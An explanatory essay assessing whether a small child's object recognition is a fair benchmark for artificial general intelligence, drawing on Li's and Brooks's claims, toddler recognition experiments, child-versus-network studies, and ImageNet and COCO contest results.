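# Whether a Three-Year-Old's Vision Is a Good Benchmark for Artificial General Intelligence

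## The claim and the people who made it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to get machines to work out what a picture shows, including which objects are in it, where they are, and what is happening. In the mid-2010s, people in the field often compared their machines to a small child. The best-known comparison comes from a talk given at the TED conference in March 2015 by Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory. In the talk, a three-year-old describes a series of photographs, and Li observes that the most advanced machines still struggle at this task. *How Humans Are Teaching Computers To See and Understand Photos* (2015), a report on the talk by the photography site PetaPixel, says that computers had long done badly with such pictures but that new methods were quickly changing that.

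Li compared a child with machines on one task at one moment. She did not say that a machine must see as well as a three-year-old to count as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Her stated interest was more practical. In talks summarized by Stanford Engineering, she said that images make up the greatest share of digital data and that computers understand them least. The nearest thing to a claim about AGI is the headline of *Fei-Fei Li* (2015), an article from the month after the talk, which continues "If We Want Machines to Think, We Need to Teach Them to See". That makes sight a condition of thought, but editors often write headlines, and this one gives no age or level of skill, so a machine with much weaker vision than a three-year-old's might satisfy it.

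### Naming, locating and describing

Researchers at the time worked on several tasks that are all called "recognition", and how a machine compares with a child depends on which task is meant.

Image classification assigns a whole picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier whose list lacks "giraffe" can't give that answer, even for a picture of a giraffe. Object detection finds each object in a picture and marks where it is, usually with a rectangle. A photograph of a kitchen might yield a dozen labelled boxes. Captioning produces a sentence about the picture, which is roughly what the child in Li's talk was doing. Li distinguished between naming objects and describing scenes. In a later interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, she described the early problem as calling out objects (there's a cat, there's a chair) and said she had once considered telling the story of a scene a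 hundred-year dream.

Neural networks made the difference. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which are set by training rather than by hand and usually start out random. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible label. A person has already labelled the photograph, so the training software can measure the network's error. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. If the picture shows a cat and the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The software then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w*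 becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. After training on millions of labelled photographs, the network can usually identify cats in photographs that weren't used in training.

Researchers favoured the convolutional network for pictures. Each unit in it is a small filter covering a patch a few pixels wide. Overlapping patches cover the whole image, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. *Seeing More Clearly*, a news article from about 2015 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, credits the progress of those years to such networks, faster computers and large collections of labelled pictures. The best-known collection was ImageNet, which Li began to build in 2007 and which held some 15 million photographs by the time of her talk. Almost 50,000 people labelled them over the internet for small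 payments. The Carnegie Mellon brain researcher Tai Sing Lee told the World Economic Forum (2016) that a human baby learns many concepts from a few examples in the real world, while a computer needs millions of labelled ones.

Captioning systems also had to produce language. According to Communications of the ACM, Microsoft's system learned from images with human-written captions. It listed words likely to apply to a picture, generated as many as 500 candidate sentences from them, and ranked the sentences by how well their meaning matched the image. Li's program at Stanford correctly captioned one photograph "little girl is eating piece of cake", but it described a baby in dungarees studying a toothbrush as a young boy holding a baseball bat.

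In the same article, Li said that computers were by then roughly as good as a three-year-old at describing the content of images, but still a long way from the level of an educated adult. This fits awkwardly with how her talk is usually remembered. It doesn't strictly contradict the talk, since "still struggle" and "roughly as good" can both be true of a system that gets the cake right and the toothbrush wrong. But anyone who cites Li for the view that machines of 2015 fell well short of a small child has to account for her saying, at about the same time, that they had more or less caught up on one version of the task.

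### Brooks and the two-year-old

Rodney Brooks had been comparing machines with small children for much longer, and he did eventually make a child's eyesight a condition of AGI. Brooks is a roboticist who led the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the 1990s he set out to build a humanoid robot with the intelligence of a two-year-old. Six years into the project, toys littered the laboratory and the engineers had become developmental psychologists and nannies, according to Graham-Rowe's *Building A Robot With Human Intelligence*, a New Scientist article that a blog reposted in 2013.

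At that stage the goal was to match all of a child's abilities. Vision became the focus because progress on it was so poor. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?* (2000), Brooks wrote that robots still could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board. A year later, in a set of short comments by roboticists that opens with Dario's *Who Wants a Nosy Butler?* (2001), he described telling objects apart as the central difficulty. Robots could by then map a building, follow a corridor and find a face, but none could reliably distinguish a mobile phone from a wallet. Brooks called this skill "effortless for small children and primates", without yet specifying an age, and thought no robot could understand the world well enough to carry out complex tasks without it. He complained that researchers had given up even discussing the problem.

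Within a few years, the goal included a child's age. Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, an article from about 2005, gives Brooks's career goals as a toddler's object recognition and a six-year-old's dexterity. Living on Earth's *The Future of Robotics* (2007), a public radio item from January, gives the toddler's age as two. By May, Brooks had four goals, which CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007) quotes: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Brooks offered these as research topics and claimed only that progress on each would let robots do more.

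In June 2008 Brooks turned the same list into requirements, describing the four abilities as capabilities that "any true AGI would have to possess". He was writing in *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He reasoned that abilities like these might have been the evolutionary foundation from which higher human intelligence emerged. This is a conjecture about how one species became intelligent, and it would take a further argument to show that every intelligent thing has to develop the same way. Brooks estimated that building a machine with all four abilities would take ten years, or possibly a hundred.

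He did not always put it so strongly. On a 2010 panel, which Discover printed as *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, he went through the four goals again and said only that progress on any of them would make robots a lot better. In Pransky's interview *Will It Be Directly In The Brain*, from around 2014, he chose "object recognition like a child" as one of two technologies he would give the world if he had a magic wand. He said machines could recognise particular images but lacked a child's grasp of categories. He had worked on the problem for his doctorate in 1977, when he thought a solution was a long way off, and he still thought so at the time of the interview.

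The strong version of the claim returned in 2018, when neural networks had been winning image contests for years. In the third part of a long essay, Brooks granted that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) had brought fantastic advances in labelling images, but he wrote that the belief that computer vision was solved was nowhere near the truth. The fourth part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), sets out the four child-based goals. It starts with the two-year-old's object recognition, which it illustrates with chairs, keys and giraffes, and asks for general competence rather than success on tests. Brooks calls the four competences "crucial" for an AGI. Just before that, he writes that without them machines will never *seem* as intelligent as people, and that with them machines would have a shot at *appearing* so. This could be a claim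 about what intelligence needs or about what people would be willing to call intelligent, and he does not separate the two. He is clearer that the four competences would not be enough, since a machine with all of them would have come only a small part of the way.

Brooks's benchmark is a two-year-old and Li's is a three-year-old, and the extra year matters mainly because of language. Describing a photograph aloud takes vocabulary and grammar as well as sight. Brooks asked for a two-year-old's ability to recognise a chair and set a separate language goal at age four. A machine with good vision could therefore fail Li's task because of poor grammar. It could also do better than its vision alone would allow, because captions are partly predictable. A system that has learned how often "riding" goes with a person on top of a horse can guess part of the sentence. Other researchers have also compared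 machines with children. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Martin Ford, in a book of interviews from Packt, that robots with the mind of a one-and-a-half-year-old would be incredibly useful. Abhinav Gupta of Carnegie Mellon, whose program NEIL taught itself 1,500 types of object in about four months of running through images, told Newsweek that with time it would come close to a child, but he gave no age.

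It makes sense to test the claim using the age Li gives and the ability Brooks describes. Child-level recognition then means recognising everyday objects, including new examples, odd views and drawings, as reliably as a typical three-year-old does, and it does not require producing fluent sentences.

### The argument in four premises

The other half of the claim concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The law of war's principle of distinction permits attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, argued that machines could not see well enough to tell the difference.

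Li and Brooks are not the source of this half. When the Discover panel turned to combat, Brooks, whose company built military robots, said that people were right to think about legal limits on machines that choose targets by themselves. He added that it might not be long before automatic systems judged better than frightened nineteen-year-olds with guns. The combined argument, with general intelligence and weapons both resting on a child's eyesight, seems to have no single author. It can still be stated:

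1. A three-year-old recognises everyday objects reliably, including new examples, odd views and drawings.
2. The machines of the mid-2010s did not.
3. General intelligence requires this ability.
4. A reliable autonomous weapon requires this ability.

If premises 2 and 3 are true, no machine of the mid-2010s was generally intelligent, and no machine will be until it can recognise objects as a child does. Premises 2 and 4 imply the corresponding conclusion about weapons.

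Most of the difficulty is in the word "requires", which makes child-level recognition a prerequisite for general intelligence. A machine could meet that prerequisite and still be unable to plan a meal. Brooks expressly denies that the ability is a sufficient condition, which would mean that any machine with it was generally intelligent. People also easily mistake an indicator for a prerequisite. An indicator is a weaker relation, a result that tends to accompany progress without being needed for it. If child-level recognition is only an indicator of general intelligence, a machine that lacks it is probably not generally intelligent, but it might be, and one would have to look at what else it can do.

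Each premise could be false independently, with different consequences. If three-year-olds are less reliable than adults assume, or reliable only with objects they know from home, then "as good as a three-year-old" is a lower bar than it appears, and a machine could meet it while making many mistakes. This would matter most for weapons, where "reliable" has to mean something stricter than "no worse than a small child".

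If machines of the mid-2010s already matched a child, as Li's remark about describing pictures partly suggests, the argument was wrong about the machines of its time. Its two claims about requirements could still be true, because machines would have met one condition for general intelligence while lacking others. Those claims could also still be true if premise 2 was true in 2015 but has since become false. In that case, the argument may have been sound when people made it, but it can no longer show that machines fall short.

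One clear case of a generally intelligent machine with poor sight or none would refute premise 3. A child's vision would then be a benchmark for vision, and at most an indicator of anything broader. Whether such a machine is possible depends partly on how AGI is defined. A definition that includes household chores will require good vision, while one limited to work done in text may not.

Premise 4 fails if some weapon can reliably pick out lawful targets by narrower means than a child's general recognition. The premise can still hold if no three-year-old can tell a soldier from a civilian, because that would show that a weapon needs child-level recognition and a good deal more.

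## What a three-year-old can recognise

Brooks gave his fullest description of a two-year-old's object recognition in 2018. A two-year-old, he writes, can see that something is meant to be a chair even if it has an unusual number of legs or is a toy for dolls. She can also look at a rock and decide whether it will do as a seat. At a public talk, he once called a two-year-old up on stage and asked her what one of his keys was. She had never seen that key before, but she told him it was a key. He also claims that a child who has never come across a giraffe needs only a single drawing, photograph, stuffed toy or few seconds' sight of the animal to recognise giraffes in any form for the rest of her life.

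These examples test different abilities, and a child could have one without the others. The key tests whether she can name a new example of a familiar category, and the odd chair tests whether she can extend a category to an unusual shape. The rock tests whether she can see what an object could be used for, which doesn't require naming it. The giraffe concerns learning, specifically how much she must see before she can recognise something. None of the examples depends on keeping track of a hidden object. Brooks relies on everyday observation for all of them, but the experimental support is much better for some than for others.

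### Familiar things and their names

Babies sort what they see long before they can talk. Henry's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old* describes a team that scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds while showing them pictures from 12 familiar categories, such as animals and trees. The team could predict from a baby's brain activity which category was on the screen. The infant brain therefore responds differently to different categories, though this doesn't show that the baby knows what a tree is. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) cites experiments in which infants of six to nine months looked towards objects that their parents named. According to *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning*, children also learn within their first year to recognise objects from different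 viewpoints and in different light.

*Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects* reports that children say nearly 700 words on average by two and a half. But a word count may overstate what a child can recognise. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, point out that a child who says "dog" may recognise any dog or only her own, and the checklists parents fill in don't distinguish the two cases.

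Yee and colleagues therefore tested recognition directly, seeing 55 children aged 18 to 24 months once each and another ten every three weeks from 18 months to about two years. On each trial the experimenter named an everyday object and the child had to pick it out of three and hand it over, so a child who guessed would be right a third of the time. With lifelike toys, such as birds, keys and spoons, the ten children were right 60% of the time at their first session and 87% at their last. One child never got five out of eight right, although the parents reported that the child was using 205 nouns by the end. Yee and colleagues suspect that the parents' count was inaccurate or that the child was unwilling to play along.

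A score of 87% is well above guessing, but it means about one mistake in eight on clear, typical examples with only two wrong answers to choose from. Three-year-olds presumably do better. Still, Brooks's girl with the key was one child with one object, and we can learn little from one such success about how often two-year-olds get things wrong.

### Shape

Most of the evidence suggests that children extend a word like "chair" to new chairs by their shape. Yee and colleagues also tested the children with what they call shape caricatures, which are two to four blocks of grey-painted Styrofoam assembled into the rough shape of an object such as a hammer or a boat. They lack the colour, texture and detail of the real objects. The ten children were right 53% of the time at the first session and 83% at the last. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Smith, in which children played with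 similar objects. Smith counted it as recognition if a child pretended to lick the ice cream or to hammer with the hammer, but not if the child only banged, stacked or rolled things. At 18 months, children recognised detailed toys but did no better than chance with the caricatures. At 24 months, they did equally well with both.

A further test measured the shape bias, the tendency to apply a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. The experimenter showed the child an invented object, called it a "dax", and asked for another dax from three others, one matching in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The ten children chose the matching shape 50% of the time at first and 69% at the end. Yee and colleagues counted a child as passing a test once she got five out of eight right and never fell below that again. On average the children passed with toys at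 session 3.5, with caricatures at session 4.8 and on the dax test at session 6.2. So children seem to recognise the bare shape of familiar things before they adopt a general rule that names go with shapes. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found the rule well established in typically developing three-year-olds.

This helps to explain how a small child can name an odd chair, but it casts doubt on Brooks's claim that she can do so even when the chair shares no visual features with any chair she has seen. An odd chair usually still has a seat and a back in the normal arrangement, and a child who can recognise a Styrofoam caricature of a chair has learned that arrangement. These experiments give no reason to expect her to recognise a chair without it.

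Recognition by shape is also still incomplete at this age. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, a project in which Smith also took part, tested toddlers on eight familiar categories. They identified silhouettes about as well as photographs, but did worse with simple solid volumes, blurred pictures and isolated patches of detail. The result for simple volumes seems to conflict with Smith's earlier finding that two-year-olds do as well with caricatures as with detailed toys. That finding may slightly overstate toddlers' ability, since the 55 children whom Yee and colleagues saw once also did worse with caricatures than with photographs. Familiarity also affects how children use shape. *Event-related potentials during word mapping to object shape predict toddlers' vocabulary size* describes an experiment in which children of 18 to 30 months matched objects they knew by how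 the parts fitted together, but matched objects they didn't know by the separate parts, ignoring the arrangement.

### Function, and learning from one example

Brooks says that two-year-olds map what they see to function. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that adults put function first when they name objects, but that infants spontaneously develop a bias towards shape and no matching bias towards function. Part of the reason is that shape is visible at once and stays the same, while a function usually becomes apparent only when someone handles the object. Function is also harder to grasp because it involves a person, an action and often a second object, such as the food in a spoon. Infants can learn to extend nouns by function if adults teach them. A toddler who calls something a chair is therefore probably relying more on its appearance than Brooks allows. The rock example is different,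 because a child can decide to sit on a rock without naming it, and can test whether it works as a seat by sitting on it.

Brooks has more support on learning from few examples. *How children generalize novel nouns* calls it remarkable that children need only a few examples to learn a word, and describes one prominent explanation, that biases such as the one for shape narrow down what a new word might mean. The dax test also involves learning from one example, but it is very easy. The child had up to 20 seconds with the dax, it stayed in view while she chose, and the right answer had exactly the same shape. Children close to two years old still got it wrong about three times in ten.

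The giraffe example requires much more. The child has to remember the animal after it has gone, then apply what she learned from a stuffed toy to a photograph, or from a photograph to a drawing. A test given within a minute of the lesson can't show that the concept will last for ever. Children also keep getting better at recognising drawings for years. *Parallel developmental changes in children's production and recognition of line drawings* reports that older children recognised drawings better than younger ones and made better use of the distinguishing details in them. The difference in the use of details remained among children with top scores on photographs. A child can therefore recognise photographs of a category easily while still learning to recognise drawings of it.

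### Children and neural networks on the same pictures

The researchers at Indiana University also tested vision models on the task they gave toddlers. Larger models generally did better, but performance depended heavily on how the pictures had been altered. Two other groups have given older children and neural networks the same pictures, but only one group included three-year-olds.

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to just under six, with an average age of 4.6. An outline of an object appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after it to cut short further processing. The child then chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One group saw complete outlines, another saw outlines with disturbed contours, and a third saw outlines with pieces missing. Four-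 and five-year-olds did better than chance in all three conditions at every duration. Three-year-olds beat chance at every duration only with complete outlines. They did so only at 200 milliseconds with disturbed contours, and only at 250 with missing pieces.

That last result is odd, since a child who can recognise a disturbed outline in 200 milliseconds should also manage it in 250. The most likely reason is that few three-year-olds contributed to any one figure. Each condition had about 42 children whose ages spanned three years, and the procedure adjusted the speed as it went along. The results suggest that recognition from broken outlines is unreliable at three and much more reliable at four, but they don't show that three-year-olds need exactly 200 milliseconds.

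Some of the networks imitated the early stages of the human visual system, in some versions with recurrent connections, which pass signals back through the network for another round of processing. The others, including a Vision Transformer and a large convolutional network named ConvNeXt, were built for accuracy alone. To test a network, Ayzenberg and Lourenco took its internal responses to photographs of two things, such as aeroplanes and cars, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then had to sort the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and between 5 and 300 training photographs, and kept each network's best result, which favoured the networks. Even so, the networks rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. They matched mainly the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or when pieces of the outline were missing. Three-year-olds were often close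 to guessing under those conditions, so matching them there is weak evidence of a network's ability.

The journal version of this work came out in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Temple University (2025), where Ayzenberg had just taken up a post, announced that the children had outperformed the best computer vision models available, but added that some models did better, all of them with more visual experience than a human being could ever have. This matters for the premise about machines because some networks had already surpassed preschoolers on a test designed to be hard, and the children's remaining advantage was that they had needed much less visual experience.

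Huber and colleagues had found much the same with older children and a different test. They recruited 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, plus nine adults, and collected 23,474 answers. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons (bear, truck, oven and so on), so a random guess had about a 6% chance of being right. The researchers made the task a game about a spy or a safari guide and left out pictures that adults had found hard, to keep up the children's morale. Some children saw pictures with up to 35% of the pixels randomly turned black or white. Others saw pictures with "eidolon" distortion, which jumbles the local structure of an image as if it were seen through rippled glass.

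Accuracy rose with age, with the largest increase between the four- to six-year-olds and the seven- to nine-year-olds. The researchers also calculated normalised accuracy, which is accuracy at a given level of distortion divided by accuracy on clear pictures. A child who gets 80% right on clear pictures and 60% on noisy ones has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. By this measure even the youngest group was nearly as robust as adults, because distortion reduced their accuracy by about the same proportion. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can overstate the robustness of weak performers, since someone who guessed every time would do no worse on distorted pictures and so appear perfectly robust. They therefore reported absolute scores as well.

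Of the five networks tested, those trained on more pictures did better. VGG-19, a well-known older network, and ResNeXt were trained on the standard ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million pictures, and both were 15% to 30% less robust than the four- to six-year-olds. BiT-M, trained on 14 million pictures, was about level with children of six or seven. SWSL, trained on 940 million, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion, reached human levels. On the moderately and heavily distorted pictures, SWAG came within two percentage points of the 13- to 15-year-olds, with both near 65%.

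Equal scores can hide different methods, so Huber and colleagues also made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the youngest children gave either of the two possible answers, they went by shape 88% of the time. All five networks relied on texture more than people did. The researchers then checked whether children and networks stumbled over the same pictures. Two observers who are both right 80% of the time will agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of pictures by luck alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this luck:

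κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 84% of pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. For distorted pictures, κ averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. Children tended to fail on the same pictures as adults, whereas networks tended to fail on different ones. An average score therefore doesn't show which objects a network will get wrong, and knowing how children behave doesn't help much in predicting them.

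### What small children miss

Small children recognise some everyday objects much better than others, although the word "reliably" in the first premise suggests even performance. In the Bern experiment, four- to six-year-olds were almost as good as adults at spotting aeroplanes in clear pictures. With clocks, adults were right 97% of the time and the children 36%. The children also had trouble with knives. Huber and colleagues conclude that children of this age recognise some categories almost as well as adults do and haven't yet acquired others. The children only had to point, not say the word, and the experimenter had already shown them a typical clock and its icon. They may have known one sort of clock but not recognised other sorts as clocks, whereas Brooks's chair example says a two-year-old can generalise in this way.

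Children don't recognise objects amid clutter or noise, in abstract form, or in unusual lighting or orientation as well as adults do until at least the age of ten, according to *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*. This is mostly compatible with the finding that four- to six-year-olds are nearly as robust as adults. A young child may lose no larger a share of her accuracy to noise than an adult does and still make many more mistakes, because she started from a lower score. Children also differ from adults in how they recognise objects. Seeing an object once normally makes people quicker to recognise it again, but Wakui, Jüttner and colleagues (2013), in *Earlier Development of Analytical than Holistic Object Recognition in Adolescence*, found that in children of seven to twelve this worked only through the route that analyses an object with attention,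 and not through the one that takes it in as a whole.

Typical three-year-olds are good at recognising clear new examples of things they already know well, and can often do it from shape alone. They are much less reliable with broken outlines, crowded scenes and less familiar categories than the phrase "as well as a three-year-old" suggests.

### A definition for testing machines

Child-level recognition needs a definition precise enough for a machine to pass or fail. A workable test uses everyday objects that typical three-year-olds know by name. A group of such children and the machine see the same unfamiliar examples of these objects, including clear photographs, silhouettes, drawings and views from odd angles. Both get the same choice of answers and the same viewing time. The machine has child-level recognition if it is right at least as often as the children on each type of image. Each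 type is scored separately because, in an average, a very high score on photographs could hide a failure on drawings.

The definition leaves out the ability to judge what a rock is good for, because that goes beyond recognising what it is, and the ability to learn giraffes from one picture, because that concerns how the recogniser learned. It also leaves out visual puzzles such as the rotated and overlaid patterns in *BabyVision* (2026). Brooks would object to defining the ability by a test, since a machine can do well on a test by means that are useless elsewhere. He wants its competence judged by people who have spent a long time with both the machine and children of the right age. His worry is fair, and it is why the definition demands several kinds of picture. But informed people may disagree about a machine however long they spend with it, and his standard gives them no way to settle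 the matter.

Age is the weakest part of the definition. Among the 55 toddlers whom Yee and colleagues tested once, the number of nouns a child used predicted recognition of shape caricatures better than age did (correlations of 0.56 and 0.43), and age added nothing useful once the researchers accounted for nouns. Children of the same age also differ widely in vocabulary. The ten children in the follow-up group used between 283 and 593 words at their last session, when they averaged 23 months. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children* found that autistic children with a stronger shape bias tended to have more advanced language.

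Language and culture add to the variation among three-year-olds. Zhang, Kim and Casillas (2026), in *Cross‐Cultural Variation in the Noun Bias in Early Vocabulary Development*, reviewed 68 papers on 28 languages and found that the predominance of nouns in children's first words varies by language. A test that asks for objects by name might therefore be harder for three-year-olds in one language than in another, even if they see equally well. The experiments described here drew on narrower groups, such as families in one small Midwestern city and schools in Bern. A year also makes a large difference at this age, as the experiment with broken outlines showed. A machine that scores between three-year-olds and four-year-olds would pass or fail depending on which age the tester chose.

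## How well machines named objects and described pictures by 2016

In 2015 several research groups reported that their programs labelled photographs more accurately than a person. If those results meant what they seemed to, the second premise of the argument was already false while people were still making it, since a machine that beats an adult should easily beat a three-year-old. The results all came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that Fei-Fei Li helped organise. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail.

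### The ImageNet challenge

The organisers chose 1,000 categories from the much larger ImageNet collection and made sure that none contained another, so a list with "beagle" could not also include "dog". From 2012 each team received about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and another 50,000 for checking progress. Teams then submitted their programs' answers for 100,000 further photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret, to a server that scored them.

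To find pictures for a category such as "whippet", the organisers searched several image search engines for the name, variants such as "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid online workers then compared the results with a definition and marked the pictures that showed a whippet. Several workers voted on each picture, and difficult categories needed more votes. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the test pictures and found only five wrong labels. The workers had a much easier job than the programs, because deciding whether a picture shows a whippet takes far less knowledge than choosing "whippet" from a list of 1,000 names. The accurate labels therefore don't show that ordinary people could do well in the contest.

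Each picture has one official label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program can't know which of the two the organisers had in mind. They therefore let each program name five categories, in any order, and counted the picture as correct if the official label was among them:

top-5 error = (pictures whose official label is not among the five) / (all test pictures)

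Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning scores up to 2014, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the winning score for 2015.

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Misread pictures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 282 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 258 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 164 |
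| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 117 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 67 |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.57% | 36 |

On the full set of 100,000 test pictures, an error of 16.4% means 16,400 misread pictures, and an error of 3.57% means 3,570. These counts would be much higher if the networks were not allowed five guesses. The best single network that He and colleagues built had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the 50,000 checking pictures, or about 2,245 mistakes, which was better than a human by the contest's measure. When only its first guess counted, its error was 19.38%, or about 9,690 mistakes, though some of those were strawberry-and-apple cases where the first guess was reasonable.

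### What changed in 2012 and 2015

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used fixed procedures, designed by researchers, to summarise each patch of a picture (by the directions of its edges, for example), and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the summaries. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a large convolutional network, now called AlexNet, directly on the photographs' raw colour values, so that training set the filters as well as the final classifier.

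The Toronto team's network had 60 million weights, enough to memorise much of its training material. To limit this, the team used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. No unit can then depend on a particular other unit, so the network has to spread what it learns more widely. The team also trained the network on graphics processors, which do many multiplications at once. The best rival entry that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods seem to have stopped improving. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

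After that, teams won by adding layers. Google's 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, had 22 layers, and Microsoft's 2015 winner had up to 152. But simply stacking more layers had stopped working. Kaiming He and colleagues trained two ordinary networks, one with 18 layers and one with 34, and the deeper one got slightly more pictures wrong on its first guess (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on the pictures it had trained on, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and using the other 16 to pass the numbers along unchanged, but the training procedure failed to find that solution.

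Their remedy was the residual network, in which a shortcut carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

Here *x* is the input, *F*(*x*) is what the layers compute from it, and *y* is the result. If the best output is 5.2 and the input is 5, the layers only have to produce 0.2. If the best output equals the input, training only has to push the weights towards zero, which is easy. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a lower error rate than the 18-layer one (25.03% against 27.88%), and much deeper networks did better still. The winning entry combined the outputs of six residual networks.

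Both advances made it practical to fit bigger networks to labelled photographs. They gave no particular reason to expect a network to recognise a drawing or a toy, which is a large part of a child's ability according to the first premise.

### One person's score

These networks beat a human top-5 error of 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) was the first paper to claim this, with a system whose error was 4.94%. The paper adds that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

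The 5.1% error rate comes from a single person. Russakovsky and colleagues found that untrained people did very badly, mostly because they did not realise the right category was on the list, so the study used two annotators who had practised. The first, who set the 5.1% figure, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. The second practised on 100, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. If the second annotator had set the standard, the winning program of 2013, at 11.7%, would already have counted as better than human. Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the paper, says people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet, and that competing against a network involved learning a lot about dog breeds.

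In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which left 120 breeds among the 1,000 categories. The annotators saw 13 example photographs of each category and could scroll through the list for as long as they liked. Some pictures of dogs, birds or monkeys took them several minutes. If all 13 examples of a Kelpie were black, an annotator might wrongly rule out "Kelpie" for a brown one. A network, by comparison, had at least 732 training photographs of each category.

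On the 1,500 pictures, the first annotator made 76 mistakes and GoogLeNet made 102, and both were wrong on 30. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 of the annotator's mistakes to fine distinctions such as breeds, 18 to not knowing that the category existed, and four to having seen too few examples. Without those 50, the annotator would have made 26 mistakes, or 1.7%. Only seven of GoogLeNet's mistakes concerned fine distinctions, and without them it would still have made 95, or 6.3%. This is rough arithmetic on one person's work, and some of the remaining mistakes come from wrong labels or from pictures crowded with objects. But it suggests that the network came close to the annotator only because the test required so much knowledge that few people have. On more ordinary recognition, the adult annotator was well ahead of the best network of 2014.

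GoogLeNet's other mistakes included 22 on small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, and 13 on photographs to which someone had applied a colour filter. Another six involved sketches, statues, soft toys and the like, and the annotator made no such mistake. Six is a small number, but ImageNet has few pictures of that kind. Brooks's child is supposed to recognise a giraffe from exactly these. (Researchers had also begun to make pictures that fooled such networks deliberately.)

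A three-year-old couldn't take this test, because she can't read the list and has never heard of a Kelpie. A network with an error of 3.57% is therefore far better than any small child at the ImageNet task, but its score is very little evidence of how it would do with the chairs, keys and spoons that she does know. The organisers' analysis gives some reason for doubt, because much of what a toddler can name is both man-made and plain, and objects of both kinds were harder to recognise. Taking the best result on each category from any entry between 2012 and 2014, the organisers found an accuracy of 97.0% for natural things and 92.8% for man-made ones. Accuracy was also lower for objects with no surface texture (90.5%) than for objects with a little (94.6%).

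The winning entry's error rate fell to 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then retired the classification contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

### Finding every object in a scene

The child in Li's talk had to deal with all the objects in an everyday scene at once. The closest test of this was the detection contest on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of more than 300,000 photographs of ordinary scenes. A program had to draw a box around every object from 80 common categories and name it.

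The usual way to judge a program's box in such a contest is to divide the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two cover together. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the program draws one of the same size but 33 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 6,700 pixels and the combined area is 13,300, so the ratio is just over 0.5. The box counts as a hit under the looser of COCO's two measures, which has a threshold of 0.5. The standard measure averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and at 0.95 the box can be off by only two pixels.

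The score must also fall when a program misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The program gives each box a confidence level. Accepting only the boxes with the highest confidence gives high precision (most of the boxes are right) but low recall (many objects are missed). Accepting more boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. The final score is the mean of average precision over the 80 categories, and a perfect program would get 100%.

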